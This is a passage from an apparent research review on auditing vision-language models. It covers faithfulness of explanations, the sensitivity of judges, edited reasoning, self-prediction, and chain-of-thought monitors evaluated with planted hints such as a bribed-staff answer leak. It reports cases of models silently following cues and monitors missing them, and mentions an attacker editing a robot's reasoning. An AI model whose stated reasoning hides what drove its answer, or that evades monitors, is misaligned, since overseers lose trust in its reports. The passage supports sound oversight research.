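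Across eight open VLMs and 5,307 pairs of everyday images, when removing an object changed a model's answer, the explanation mentioned that object in only 34% to 59% of cases, depending on the model, the dataset and whether the explanation came before or after the answer. A score calculated over all the answers hides this. When Qwen3.5-9B answered first and explained afterwards on one dataset, removal changed 313 of 2,841 answers, and the explanations mentioned the object in 181 of those cases (58%). The score over all the answers counts only the other 132 as failures out of 2,841, which gives 95.4%.

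For the control, the researchers told the same editor to preserve everything in the picture. This still changed some of Qwen3.5-9B's answers:

| Order | Answers changed by removing an object | Answers changed by an edit meant to change nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, then explanation | 9.4% | 3.6% |
| Reasoning, then answer | 13.8% | 8.0% |

The study rightly concludes that editing flaws alone don't explain the effect of removing objects. But when the model reasoned first, the empty edit changed more than half as many answers as the edit that removed an object. So in some of the cases that count against an explanation, the answer may have changed for reasons unrelated to the missing object.

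This also complicates another of the study's findings. For all eight models on both datasets, explanations written after the answer tracked the effect of removing an object more closely than chains of thought did, which the study takes as greater faithfulness. On one dataset, the average correlation between the size of the effect and whether the text mentioned the object was 0.303 for explanations and 0.200 for chains of thought. But answers that followed a chain of thought also changed more after the empty edit, and random changes weaken any correlation. Auditors should run the same control on their own films before treating an omission as evidence that an explanation is unfaithful.

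### How the judge changes the score

Ding and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash again with a different language model extracting the features and judging the replies.

| Extractor and judge | Score with FLUX.1 editor | Score with Gemini editor |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.674 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.555 | 0.584 |

Changing the image editor moved the score by at most 0.03. Keeping the same editor but changing the extractor and judge lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 0.674 to 0.555. If a hospital accepted only models that score at least 0.6, the model would pass with the first extractor and judge and fail with the second. A supplier who could choose between the two pairs could pass by picking the one that gives the higher score.

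It is unclear how much of the drop comes from judging. The extractor chooses which features to edit, so the two setups gave the model partly different tests. To separate the causes, an auditor could have both judges grade the same replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have favoured a model from its own family, but Ding and colleagues report the comparison for only one tested model, so their results can't confirm this. They recommend always using the more powerful language model, but its score could still be wrong, since a more capable judge can be too lenient.

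Scores in the later benchmark also depend on which model does the extracting and judging, though less so. With one editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.60 when Qwen3-235B did both and 0.54 when GPT-5.2 did. Qwen3-235B gave the higher score here, although it had been the stricter judge in the first study. The difference of 0.06 compares with a standard deviation of about 0.04 across five repeated runs with one setup.

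*EDCT-Bench* checks its scores against human judgments. Two annotators agreed on 88 of 100 edits, and the automatic score agreed with one of them on 86 of 100 and with the other on 99 of 112. This is good agreement for grading single replies, but it is less reassuring when the average score is near a threshold, because 14 disagreements in 100 could move the average by as much as 0.14 if they all went the same way.

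Classifiers can disagree about whether an explanation is faithful because they apply different criteria. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 chains of thought, all from cases where a planted hint had changed a text-only model's answer. A keyword search classified 74.4% of the chains as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, classified 69.7% as faithful.

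The two methods differed most on hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people. The panel method counted 97.3% of the reasoning chains for these hints as faithful, while Sonnet counted 53.9%. Only the panel method accepted the reasoning in 883 cases, and only Sonnet did in two. A chain that mentions a professor's opinion but then gives other grounds for the answer would pass a test of whether the hint is mentioned, but not whether it is given as a reason. The choice of method also affected rankings, with Qwen3.5-27B first of 12 models under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet.

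A threshold such as 0.6 is therefore meaningful only for a fixed extractor, judge, set of instructions and image editor. An auditor should choose these before seeing any results, run at least one alternative judge, and have people grade a sample of the replies. If the verdict depends on the judge, the auditor should report the test as inconclusive.

### Editing the reasoning before the answer

Bhowal and colleagues tested whether a medical model's answer follows its stated reasoning. Their method, CoT-Mediate, keeps the image the same and uses GPT-4o-mini to change one clinical detail in the model's written reasoning, such as a finding's presence, size, severity or side. GPT-4o-mini is also used to identify which answer the edited text implies. For example, LLaVA-Med's output described the outline of the heart as appearing enlarged. Changing "enlarged" to "normal" would imply the opposite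 answer about whether the heart is enlarged.

They ran the test on LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, using questions from VQA-RAD, a collection of clinicians' questions about X-rays and other scans. The main results cover about 400 to 480 closed questions per model, mostly yes/no. They put the edited text either in the prompt, under a label, or in place of the model's own reasoning, so that the model only had to continue with an answer. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that the edited text implied.

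| Position and label of the edited text | LLaVA-Med (%) | MedGemma (%) |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt as "Evidence", with an order to rely on it | 33.3 | 55.9 |
| In the prompt as "Evidence", without the order | 34.3 | 46.9 |
| In the prompt as a senior radiologist's note | 24.2 | 46.1 |
| In the prompt as a medical student's note | 24.0 | 42.5 |
| In the prompt as "Your own earlier finding" | 16.0 | 45.9 |
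| In the place of the model's own reasoning | 73.5 | 61.6 |

Whether LLaVA-Med followed the edited text depended heavily on where the text appeared. It did so in 73.5% of cases when the text was placed where its reasoning would be, but in only 16.0% when the prompt described the same text as its own earlier finding. MedGemma followed the edited text more often when it was moved from the prompt to the reasoning, by 4.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3) on the questions that both tests could use. Rewording the reasoning without changing any clinical facts altered at most 3.3% of either model's answers, so the effect comes from the changed detail, not the new wording.

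An auditor who tested LLaVA-Med only through the prompt would conclude that its answers mostly don't depend on its reasoning. Replacing the reasoning itself would lead to the opposite conclusion. This second test is closer to how the model normally works, but it requires software that lets the auditor write the start of the model's reply.

Bhowal and colleagues show that editing a model's reasoning can change its answer, which matters to anyone who monitors models by reading their reasoning. They also infer that the reasoning such a model writes is what produced its answer. Their test doesn't support this, because a model that follows edited text may not have needed its original reasoning. Jang and colleagues ran a similar check on their retinal models by inserting a statement of the decision, and they treat it only as a test of sensitivity to text.

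The edits also contradict the image whenever the original reasoning was right, so a high score can mean that the model relies on the text more than the image. With the edited text in the prompt, MedGemma's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 47.6%. The edit changed 55.9% of its answers when the model had the real image and 68.3% when plain grey replaced it, so the image prevented some of these changes, but not most. A hospital might reasonably prefer a model that detects when its written reasoning doesn't match the image, even though such a model would score lower.

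LLaVA-Med's result needs particular caution. Its reasoning averaged 10.7 words, compared with 29.5 for MedGemma, and reasoning that short may only restate the answer. LLaVA-Med also did not put its reasoning in the requested format, so the researchers had to separate the justification from the answer. The justification may not have come first in the original reply, in which case the test treated it as a basis for the answer when it had not been one.

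The results also varied with the type of detail that Bhowal and colleagues changed. When they edited the presence or absence of a finding in the model's reasoning, LLaVA-Med followed 86.0% of the edits and MedGemma 74.3%. When they swapped left and right, the models followed only 5 of 29 and 18 of 38 edits, respectively. The samples are small, but an error about the side can lead to treatment of the wrong side, and an overall score would hide this weakness. No experts checked GPT-4o-mini's edits or the answers it generated to match them, so a mistake about what "left" implies in a particular question would count against the model being tested.

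Editing a model's reasoning also changes its behavior outside medicine. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested this on a model that controls a robot. When the instruction was corrupted, inserting correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. Corrupting the reasoning under a correct instruction lowered the success rate by 20.8 points, so an attacker who can edit the reasoning can make the robot fail more often.

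Text written by someone else may still be a poor substitute for what the model would have written. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that artificial edits to language models' reasoning had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with resampling, which means letting a model write many continuations and choosing one with the desired property. Edits can have large effects, as they did in CoT-Mediate, but an auditor could check them by resampling. If a model's reasoning about one film sometimes places a finding on the left and sometimes on the right, the auditor can compare the answers that follow each version without writing any of the reasoning.

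## Asking models which input their answer depended on

An auditor can also ask a model that was given both an X-ray and a doctor's note whether it would have reached the same answer from the note alone, or ask a model that was given only the note whether the X-ray would change its answer. These replies are easy to check, because the auditor can remove or supply the X-ray and run the model again.

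Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested eight open-weight VLMs from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families this way, along with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They measured behavioural faithfulness by comparing each model's statements with its subsequent behaviour. None of their four tasks is medical.

| Task | The two inputs | How the inputs relate | Items |
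|---|---|---|---|
| Name a movie's genres | Plot summary, poster | Varies by movie | 625 summaries of 300 movies |
| Decide whether a function is even, odd or neither | Formula, graph | Same information | 384 |
| Find the maximum flow through a network | Table of capacities, drawing | Same information | 128 |
| Answer a question about a driving scene | Two sets of three camera views | One set usually holds the decisive view | 55 |

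### The rule for classing an answer

Each model answered every item with both inputs and with each input alone, under two prompts. The plain prompt asked only for an answer. The self-report prompt also asked the model to say, in the same reply, what it would answer if given a different set of inputs.

An input counts as enough if the model gives the same answer with that input alone as with both inputs. For example, if a model answers "Crime, Drama, Thriller" when given the plot and the poster, the plot is enough if the model gives the same answer without the poster.

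| | Plot alone | Poster alone | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model states | Crime, Drama, Thriller | Thriller | Plot only |
| What the model does | Crime, Drama | Horror, Thriller | Both |

The model answered that it needed only the plot, but neither the plot nor the poster alone gives the full list, so the rule classes the answer as depending on both. If each input alone had given the full list, the class would be "either". The rule assigns "both" by elimination, so a model whose answers shift with any change to the prompt would often be put in that class even if it hardly used the poster.

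The next table gives the percentage of answers in each class over all ten models, as stated and then as measured.

| Class | Movies | Parity | Maximum flow | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (or camera set A) only | 48.8 / 25.5 | 5.5 / 17.9 | 6.5 / 28.7 | 30.4 / 21.6 |
| Image (or camera set B) only | 8.3 / 16.9 | 1.8 / 0.9 | 3.1 / 5.8 | 27.2 / 14.3 |
| Either | 28.6 / 19.6 | 92.6 / 80.9 | 88.3 / 54.6 | 41.3 / 59.3 |
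| Both | 14.3 / 38.0 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 2.1 / 10.9 | 1.1 / 4.9 |

Javadov and colleagues conclude that models overstate how often one input is enough. Adding the "either" row to each single-input row shows that this depends on the input and the task. On movies, the models stated that the plot was enough for 77.4% of answers, but it was enough for only 45.1%. They did not overstate the poster in the same way (36.9% stated, 36.5% actual). On maximum flow, they overstated the drawing most (91.4% stated, 60.4% actual). On the driving questions, they understated how often each camera set was enough.

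These are totals, so they don't show whether the stated and actual classes matched on the same items. Javadov and colleagues report that, for two small Gemma models, the classes matched on a median of 41.9% of items.

### Predicting the effect of a missing input

In the other half of the test, a model received one of the two inputs and stated the answer it would give with both. It then reported either that its input settled the answer or, as a warning, that it did not and the missing input would change the answer. The test covered 80 combinations of ten models, four tasks and two single-input conditions. The table gives the median percentage for each task across its 20 combinations.

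| Task | Predicted change | Actual change | Answers with a warning | Warnings followed by a change | Changed answers that had a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 9.6 | 70.1 | 11.6 | 77.6 | 13.9 |
| Parity | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.1 | 29.4 | 0.0 |
| Maximum flow | 0.0 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Driving | 1.8 | 28.7 | 16.5 | 100 | 58.6 |

Actual change exceeded predicted change in 78 of the 80 combinations, and no answer changed in the other two. This count is less decisive than it seems because the models predicted no changes in 34 of the 40 combinations for parity and maximum flow, so a single changed answer was enough to exceed the prediction.

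Repeating the current answer can also be a sensible guess when a change is likely. Suppose a model has only the poster, and its list of genres has a 40% chance of staying the same once it is given the plot. Six other lists each have a 10% chance. The current list is the best single guess, so the model would predict no change and be wrong 60% of the time. A low rate of predicted change therefore doesn't prove that the models assigned a low probability to change.

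The warnings are better evidence, because the right choice in this example is to warn. On movies, the models had given no warning for about 86% of the answers that changed, which Javadov and colleagues call silent sufficiency failures. The warnings the models did give were right 77.6% of the time. Javadov and colleagues describe them as precise, but 70.1% of all answers on movies changed, so random warnings would have been right nearly as often.

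On parity and maximum flow, the missing input contains nothing new, so the problem can be solved without it, and a model that gives no warning is correct in that sense. But the model itself may still need that input to answer correctly. The models did better with text than with pictures in 19 of 20 comparisons, by a median of 31.6 points on maximum flow, and restoring the text changed 81.7% of one model's answers. An auditor who asks whether the evidence is sufficient needs to specify whether this means sufficient in principle or for the model being audited.

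### Missing evidence in driving scenes and videos

The driving task has only 55 questions, so one question changes accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. It is useful because people had marked the camera view that supports the answer for 52 of them. The models were more accurate with the set containing that view, by a median of 27.9 points.

When a model's statement identified one set as decisive, that set was the marked one in 283 of 291 cases (97.3%). When a model's behaviour indicated that its answer depended on one set, that set was the marked one in 152 of 175 cases (86.9%). The statements therefore matched the location of the evidence more closely than they matched what the answers depended on, which makes them plausible but does not make them faithful. They may also have been easy to get right, because the front camera was decisive for 38 of the 52 questions and always naming the set with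 the front camera would have been correct at least 73% of the time.

*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 2,830 driving questions. Each question appeared once with all the views needed to answer it and once with some of them missing, when the correct response was to decline. Five open models still answered in 30% to 71% of the cases with missing views.

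The best model, Gemma-4-12B, answered 67.3% of the complete versions correctly and declined to answer 69.5% of the incomplete ones, but it did both for only 44.4% of questions. On questions about whether something was moving, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83% correctly when it had the evidence, but it also declined without the evidence for just 1% of questions, a failure that its accuracy on complete inputs did not reveal.

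After Nguyen and colleagues trained Gemma and Qwen to decline the incomplete versions, the share that the models answered anyway fell from 30.4% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 50.7% to 1.7% for Qwen. Accuracy on the complete versions rose. Nguyen and colleagues tested the models on new scenes but built the questions in the same way as the training questions, so the models may be less reliable when evidence is missing for some other reason.

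A model that refuses to answer in one situation may answer in another. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) found that, with no images at all, Gemma 4 31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 about counting, while three other models never refused. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026), GPT-6.1 Terra refused 47.9% of unanswerable questions when given a video that lacked the answer, but only 5.2% when given no video. This fits the mirages that Asadi and colleagues found. A hospital that tests a model only by withholding X-rays would learn little about how it responds to an X-ray that doesn't show enough to answer the question.

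### How far the results depend on the prompt

The self-report prompt included a hint that repeating the answer was expected whenever the missing input would add nothing. Javadov and colleagues suspected that this hint lowered the predictions, so they tried four other wordings on the largest non-sparse model of each open-weight family. Removing the hint raised the median predicted change on movies from 10.3% to 32.0%, compared with an actual change of 68.8%. Across all four wordings, actual change exceeded predicted change in 52 of 64 combinations, equalled it in eight and fell below it in four. Models therefore underestimated the change fairly consistently, but the size of the underestimate depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

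Switching on step-by-step reasoning made little difference overall. The median gap between actual and predicted change was 42.1 points without reasoning and 40.9 with it. But this check covers only two small Gemma models, because the small Qwen models often ran out of space before they answered and the other six did not run with reasoning. Reasoning did help one Gemma model when it had only the poster, raising the share of changed answers with a warning from 6.2% to 58.1%. It would be unsafe to assume that larger reasoning models fail as often as the main results suggest.

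A more serious difficulty is that the main comparison uses two different prompts. It takes the answer from one input under the self-report prompt and the answer from both inputs under the plain prompt, so some changes could come from the prompt. Javadov and colleagues repeated the comparison for the eight open-weight models with the plain prompt on both sides. On movies, the share of answers that actually changed fell from 72.2% to 60.6%, still far above the predicted 8.8%.

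That removes the mismatch but doesn't show how stable the answers were. Switching between the prompts without changing the input altered a median of 59.8% of the single-input movie answers, so restoring a missing input changed the genre lists about as much as rewording the request did. The difference was clearer on maximum flow (26.0% against 17.4%) and driving (26.2% against 19.0%).

Part of the reason is that one added or dropped genre counts as a change. When Javadov and colleagues instead treated two lists as the same if they shared at least half of their combined genres, actual change fell to 22.1% and predicted change to 0.4%. They consider this rule too lenient to replace the original, but the drop suggests that many of the changes were small.

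Javadov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the restored evidence from a general sensitivity to different input. A control that adds a blank or unrelated poster, like the empty edits in the previous section, would help separate the two. The movie results show that models predict their own answers badly, but until someone runs that control, they don't show that the missing poster or plot held evidence the models needed in 70% of cases.

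### Models that break their own rules

A model may also state a general rule and then not follow it. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked five VLMs and 173 people how much of an object must be a given colour before the object counts as that colour. They also showed the models and people line drawings with anywhere from none to all of the object coloured in, and asked what colour it was. A model that sets the threshold at 50% should call an apple that is 20% red "white".

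GPT-5-mini broke its rule in nearly 60% of cases on objects with a familiar colour. That figure probably covers the amounts of colouring at which it did worst, because its average deviation from its rule over all amounts was 25 percentage points. The average for Claude Opus 4.6, the most faithful model, was 9 points. GPT-5-mini could estimate quite accurately how much of a drawing was coloured, so misjudging the amount doesn't explain its failures. It might explain some of the failures of GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, which overestimated the amount.

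Nemitz and colleagues conclude that people follow their rules, which seems generous. People who stated a rule before seeing the drawings set the threshold for naming the colour at 60% coverage on average, but began naming it at about 33%. The researchers attribute the gap to a known tendency to overestimate coverage by 10% to 20%, but even adding 20 points to 33% gives only 53%.

A firmer difference is that the models were 5 to 32 points less faithful on objects in their usual colours than on plain shapes with similar amounts of colour, while people showed no such gap. The models' knowledge of usual colours, such as red for apples, apparently overrode the rule.

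The rules also changed with the picture. Qwen3.5-9B's stated threshold rose from 30% for uncoloured objects to over 60% for fully coloured ones. Thresholds didn't drift this way when the models stated them before seeing any drawing. An auditor should therefore ask for the rule before showing the model any X-rays, then apply it to all of them.

### Explanations that help others predict a model

More encouraging evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 language models on text descriptions, such as a patient's age and symptoms, with questions such as whether the patient has heart disease. The model answered and explained its answer. Five other models then tried to predict what it would answer for a second, real record that differed in at most two features. They made one prediction with the explanation and one without. The score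 is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain from an explanation is the increase in accuracy divided by the original error rate, so raising accuracy from 70% to 79% is a gain of 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of records, gains ranged from 11% to 37% depending on the model, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. By subject, they ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

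Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation was based on a principle of not intervening, but it chose to swerve when the men and women changed places.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain was 1.7 to 4.3 points higher with the original explanations, a small but consistent advantage that the researchers take as a sign of privileged self-knowledge. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with those from other models. Across the five families, the substitutes delivered 88% to 95% of the benefit, so another capable model could have written most of what helped the predictors.

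Blandfort and Pawar (2026) report a similar but harsher result in *Strangers to Themselves*. They asked language models to predict their own behaviour in nine tests, including whether they would lie under pressure. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with what the models did. Showing the models the exact test items raised this to 0.24, but asking them about capable AI agents in general, instead of about themselves, did just as well, at 0.28.

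### Why the findings differ

The three main studies mostly measure different things.

| | Who predicts the answer | What the predictor knows | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javadov and colleagues, missing input | The model itself | Not what the missing input contains | Actual change compared with predicted change |
| Nemitz and colleagues | Researchers, by applying the stated rule | The exact amount of colour | How often decisions follow the rule |
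| Mayne and colleagues | Other models | The full second record | Improvement over having no explanation |

The second column matters most. A predictor in Mayne and colleagues' study can read that the new patient is older and apply the explanation's claim about age, but a model given only a movie poster has to predict its response to a plot it hasn't read. The model could fail at this prediction even if it can explain its reasoning well enough to help an observer.

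The scores also set different standards. In the example above, the explanation helps, but the observer is still wrong 21% of the time. Mayne and colleagues describe their score as an average that may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. An auditor could reasonably use explanations to form expectations about a model but refuse to rely on a single explanation for an individual patient.

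The studies give mixed evidence on whether models have special knowledge of themselves. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that language models were unreliable at editing an input to change their own answer, and that instructing them to predict their response first barely helped. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found some skill, though far from perfect, at predicting whether a changed prompt would change an answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that training on the results of such experiments improves these predictions. Together with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, this suggests that self-knowledge is limited and trainable, but all of this evidence comes from text.

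If the X-ray is available, an auditor has little reason to ask the model whether the image would change its answer, because they can run the model again with the X-ray included. A model's warning that an X-ray could change its answer matters when the X-ray is missing, but then nobody can check the warning. A hospital that wants to rely on these warnings would first need to test them on complete cases. It would run the model without the X-rays, run it again with them, and count how many of the changed answers had come with a warning.

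## Reading a model's reasoning for safety monitoring

An auditor can swap images and rerun a model, but there may not be time for that when the model is processing a live camera feed. A common alternative is to have a monitor, either a person or a second AI model, read the first model's reasoning and object if something looks wrong.

Suppose a VLM in a factory receives a camera picture and a maintenance log, and must say whether a machine can start. According to the log, the area is empty, but the picture shows a worker beside the machine. The model answers "Safe to start". A good monitor would notice that the answer came from the log, but it can do so only if the model's reasoning shows which input mattered, and models often misreport this when asked directly.

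### Planting a cue that contradicts the picture

Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, tested monitors on maths problems presented entirely as images, including the question. They added a line of text suggesting a wrong answer. One version attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another to a leak by a bribed member of staff. They kept only the problems that a model usually got right without the cue, so a shift towards the suggested answer had to come from the text.

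They measured this shift as the total effect:

total effect = P(suggested answer, with cue) − P(suggested answer, without cue)

They estimated the probability that a model picks the suggested answer with and without the cue, using ten replies per problem. If a model picks that answer in 40% of replies with the cue and 10% without it, the total effect is 0.30. So of every 40 suggested answers the model gives with the cue, about 30 are due to the cue, and the model would have given the other 10 anyway.

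The monitorability score, which Guan and colleagues developed for text-only models, combines two rates. Sensitivity is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it passes. Leaving aside the correction for answers the model would have given anyway,

score = sensitivity × specificity

A perfect monitor scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because its specificity is 0, so a score below 0.25 can mean the monitor nearly always gives the same verdict.

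The score doesn't account for how rare the problem is. Suppose a factory monitor has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 each, which gives a score of 0.64, and misleading text decides 20 of every 1,000 hazard assessments. The monitor would catch 16 of the 20 but also flag 196 sound assessments, so only about one alarm in 13 would be real.

### Why two monitors do well on different models

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues compared two monitoring tasks, using Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct as the monitor for both. In the first, the monitor received the cue and judged whether it had influenced the model's answer. In the second, the monitor received no information about a cue and judged only whether the model had based its answer on the image. The second task is closer to real use, where nobody knows in advance which piece of text will mislead the model.

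The study tested two Qwen2.5-VL models, which had ordinary instruction tuning, and two Qwen3-VL-Thinking models, which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. The cue-aware monitor did better on the reasoning-trained models, which tend to mention the cue. The image-or-text monitor did better on the instruction-tuned models, whose short reasoning often visibly fails to support the answer.

In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, noted that this was not among the options, and chose 90°, the answer from the bribed member of staff, without mentioning the bribe. Because the cue-aware monitor was instructed to look for an explicit mention of the cue, it concluded that the model had ignored it. The other monitor correctly judged that the answer wasn't based on the image, because it didn't follow from the reasoning. That monitor would probably have given the same verdict if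 the model had made a mistake and then guessed.

The example for a reasoning-trained model had the opposite result. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly derived a length of 2√3 from the diagram, checked it, and then gave the professor's answer of 6 because it took the prompt as an instruction to follow the professor. The cue-aware monitor caught this, but the image-or-text monitor classified the answer as visually grounded because nearly all of the reasoning was about the diagram.

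Sánchez Villegas and colleagues conclude that long, fluent reasoning can hide reliance on text. That is plausible, but this example is weak evidence for it, because the model's output included the reason for changing its answer. The monitor misreported the final answer as 2√3. It also didn't follow its instructions, which say that an answer contradicting the observations from the image doesn't count as relying on the image. An auditor could reduce such errors by giving the monitor the final answer separately and asking whether the reasoning supports it.

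Errors are harder to catch when all of the reasoning supports the wrong answer. If the factory model writes "The floor around the machine is clear, with nobody in view", the sentence reads like an observation even if the model took it from the log. The wording doesn't show whether the claim came from the picture or the log, so the monitor has to look at the picture. Longer reasoning can contain more such sentences, and a few true ones about the lighting or the machine would make the false one more convincing.

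A different monitor, InternVL3-38B, detected the cue about as well but was worse at judging reliance on the image for all four models. In a check with one cue and two models, GPT-5.4-mini did about as well as the original monitor on the image-or-text task. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues take this as a sign that the difficulty isn't simply due to a weak monitor. But GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and a much stronger one might do better. The two groups of models also come from different generations of Qwen, so training in reasoning may not be the only reason they differ.

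Images can also contain text, which makes the two harder to separate. When the researchers put the cues inside the picture, most had about the same effect as they did in text and were about as easy to detect. One subtle cue, a line of debugging output, affected most models too little to study as text but did influence them as part of the image. A factory camera can also capture writing, such as an outdated sign saying that a machine is off. A model that relies on the sign has used the image, so a monitor that checks only for reliance on the image would approve the model's reasoning.

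### Early commitment

A model's reasoning is less informative if the model settled on its answer before writing most of the reasoning. To check for this, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues cut off the reasoning of 18 VLMs after each step, asked for an answer and recorded the probability of each option. The models often settled on their final answer before the reasoning started or within the first few steps, and later steps mostly reinforced it, a pattern the researchers call answer inertia.

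In one problem, two lines cross and the angles in question are opposite each other, so both are 50°. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking favoured 50° before it wrote anything, but switched to 130° after a first step that only restated the problem. It then argued that the two angles lie along a straight line and must add up to 180°. The argument refers to the diagram and applies a real rule of geometry, so a monitor that didn't check the diagram could easily accept it.

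The counts for two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B suggest that inertia is only a tendency. Each row of the table covers 436 problems. Net gain is the share of wrong initial answers that reasoning corrected, minus the share of right ones it overturned.

| Model | Where the information is | Right before reasoning | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Mostly text | 272 | 96 of 164 | 30 of 272 | 0.48 |
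| Instruct | Image only | 153 | 146 of 283 | 47 of 153 | 0.21 |
| Thinking | Mostly text | 127 | 185 of 309 | 5 of 127 | 0.56 |
| Thinking | Image only | 108 | 162 of 328 | 16 of 108 | 0.35 |

On the image-only problems, reasoning changed whether the answer was right in more than 40% of cases for both models. It also helped them less on these problems than on mostly-text ones. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues report the opposite trend for instruction-tuned models in general, so the 8B Instruct model may be an exception.

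The Thinking model's initial answers may be guesses rather than commitments. It got 25% of the image-only problems right without reasoning, which is what guessing among four options would give. An answer forced from a model that normally reasons first may be a poor predictor of what it would conclude after reasoning.

When the same Thinking model could reason at any length, the median wrong answer had settled by the first step and the median right answer by the sixth. An answer that settles early might be a mild warning sign for this model, but in the reasoning version of InternVL3.5-8B, right and wrong answers differed little in when they settled.

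Early commitment to an answer doesn't show which modality determined it. A model shown a worker beside the machine may immediately and correctly settle on "Not safe". To find out whether the picture or the log led to that answer, an auditor still has to change one of them.

### Checking the decision, the evidence and the response to changes

*EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) tests whether a VLM that responds safely does so for the right reason. The benchmark has 1,181 pairs of an image and a user's request, plus 2,452 edited versions. The cases concern what an assistant should say to a user, but the method would also suit live camera monitoring.

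Suppose a user sends a photograph of two bottles and asks whether to mix them for a stronger cleaner. The request is dangerous if the labels show bleach and ammonia. The test has three parts:

1. The model replies as it normally would. The right response may be to answer, answer with caution, warn or refuse.
2. In a separate request, the model reports the evidence in the text and the image, how the two combine, and what a safe response would be.
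3. The model replies to edited versions. If the second bottle now contains water, it should stop treating the request as dangerous.

GPT-5.4 judges the results against reference answers. The table gives percentages for six of the eleven models. "Missed danger" is the share of unsafe requests that the model answered without a warning or refusal. "Decision and evidence" requires the right decision, the right source of risk and at least partly correct evidence. "Adapts" is the share of cases in which the model treated the original as unsafe and the edited version as safe.

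| Model | Right decision | Missed danger | Evidence score | Decision and evidence | Adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.8 | 32.0 | 60.2 | 18.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 51.9 | 38.7 | 71.9 | 25.6 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.0 | 54.0 | 69.1 | 29.3 | 41.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.5 | 20.7 | 75.1 | 26.1 | 58.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 31.0 | 61.1 | 69.9 | 13.5 | 35.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 27.6 | 67.7 | 21.4 | 6.1 | 30.4 |

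Models were much better at finding evidence than at combining it. The eleven models averaged about 71% on evidence in the text and on evidence in the image, but only 43.6% on how the two relate. In the cleaning example, a model might read both labels but fail to identify the mixture as the danger.

The last column is the product of two rates. Claude Opus 4.6 treated 77.9% of the dangerous originals as unsafe and stopped doing so in 74.9% of those cases once the danger was gone, which gives 58.4%. Doubao stopped in 96.4% of cases but had recognised only 37.0% of the dangers. An auditor should ask for both rates, because a model that misses hazards needs a different remedy from one that keeps flagging them after they are gone.

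In 29.8% of all cases, the decision was right but the reported evidence was flawed or incomplete, compared with 9.8% in which both were right. Li and Liu call the larger group "heuristic success" and suggest that many of these decisions come from shallow habits, such as refusing whenever a sensitive word appears. But models report their evidence in response to a separate request, and they sometimes make a different decision there than in their normal replies. Doubao made the right decision in 51.1% of its reports but only 31.0% of its normal replies. A model could therefore use the right evidence in its reply and describe it badly in its report, or use flawed evidence in its reply and report the right evidence. Li and Liu claim to measure only the evidence a model can report and how it responds to edits, not its internal process.

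To check the judge, two people labelled 200 cases without seeing its verdicts. The judge agreed with them on 92.5% of decisions, 88.0% of risk sources and 84.3% of evidence items. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89, 0.83 and 0.78 respectively. But Li and Liu's strictest score requires all four evidence items to be correct. If disagreements were independent across items, the judge and the people would agree on all four only about half the time.

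GPT-5.4 wrote the reference evidence and also serves as the judge, without seeing the image. If the reference overlooks a hazard, a model that correctly reports it may lose marks. A safety team that adopts the method would do better to have people write the reference evidence for at least a sample of its own camera scenes.

### Evidence from driving

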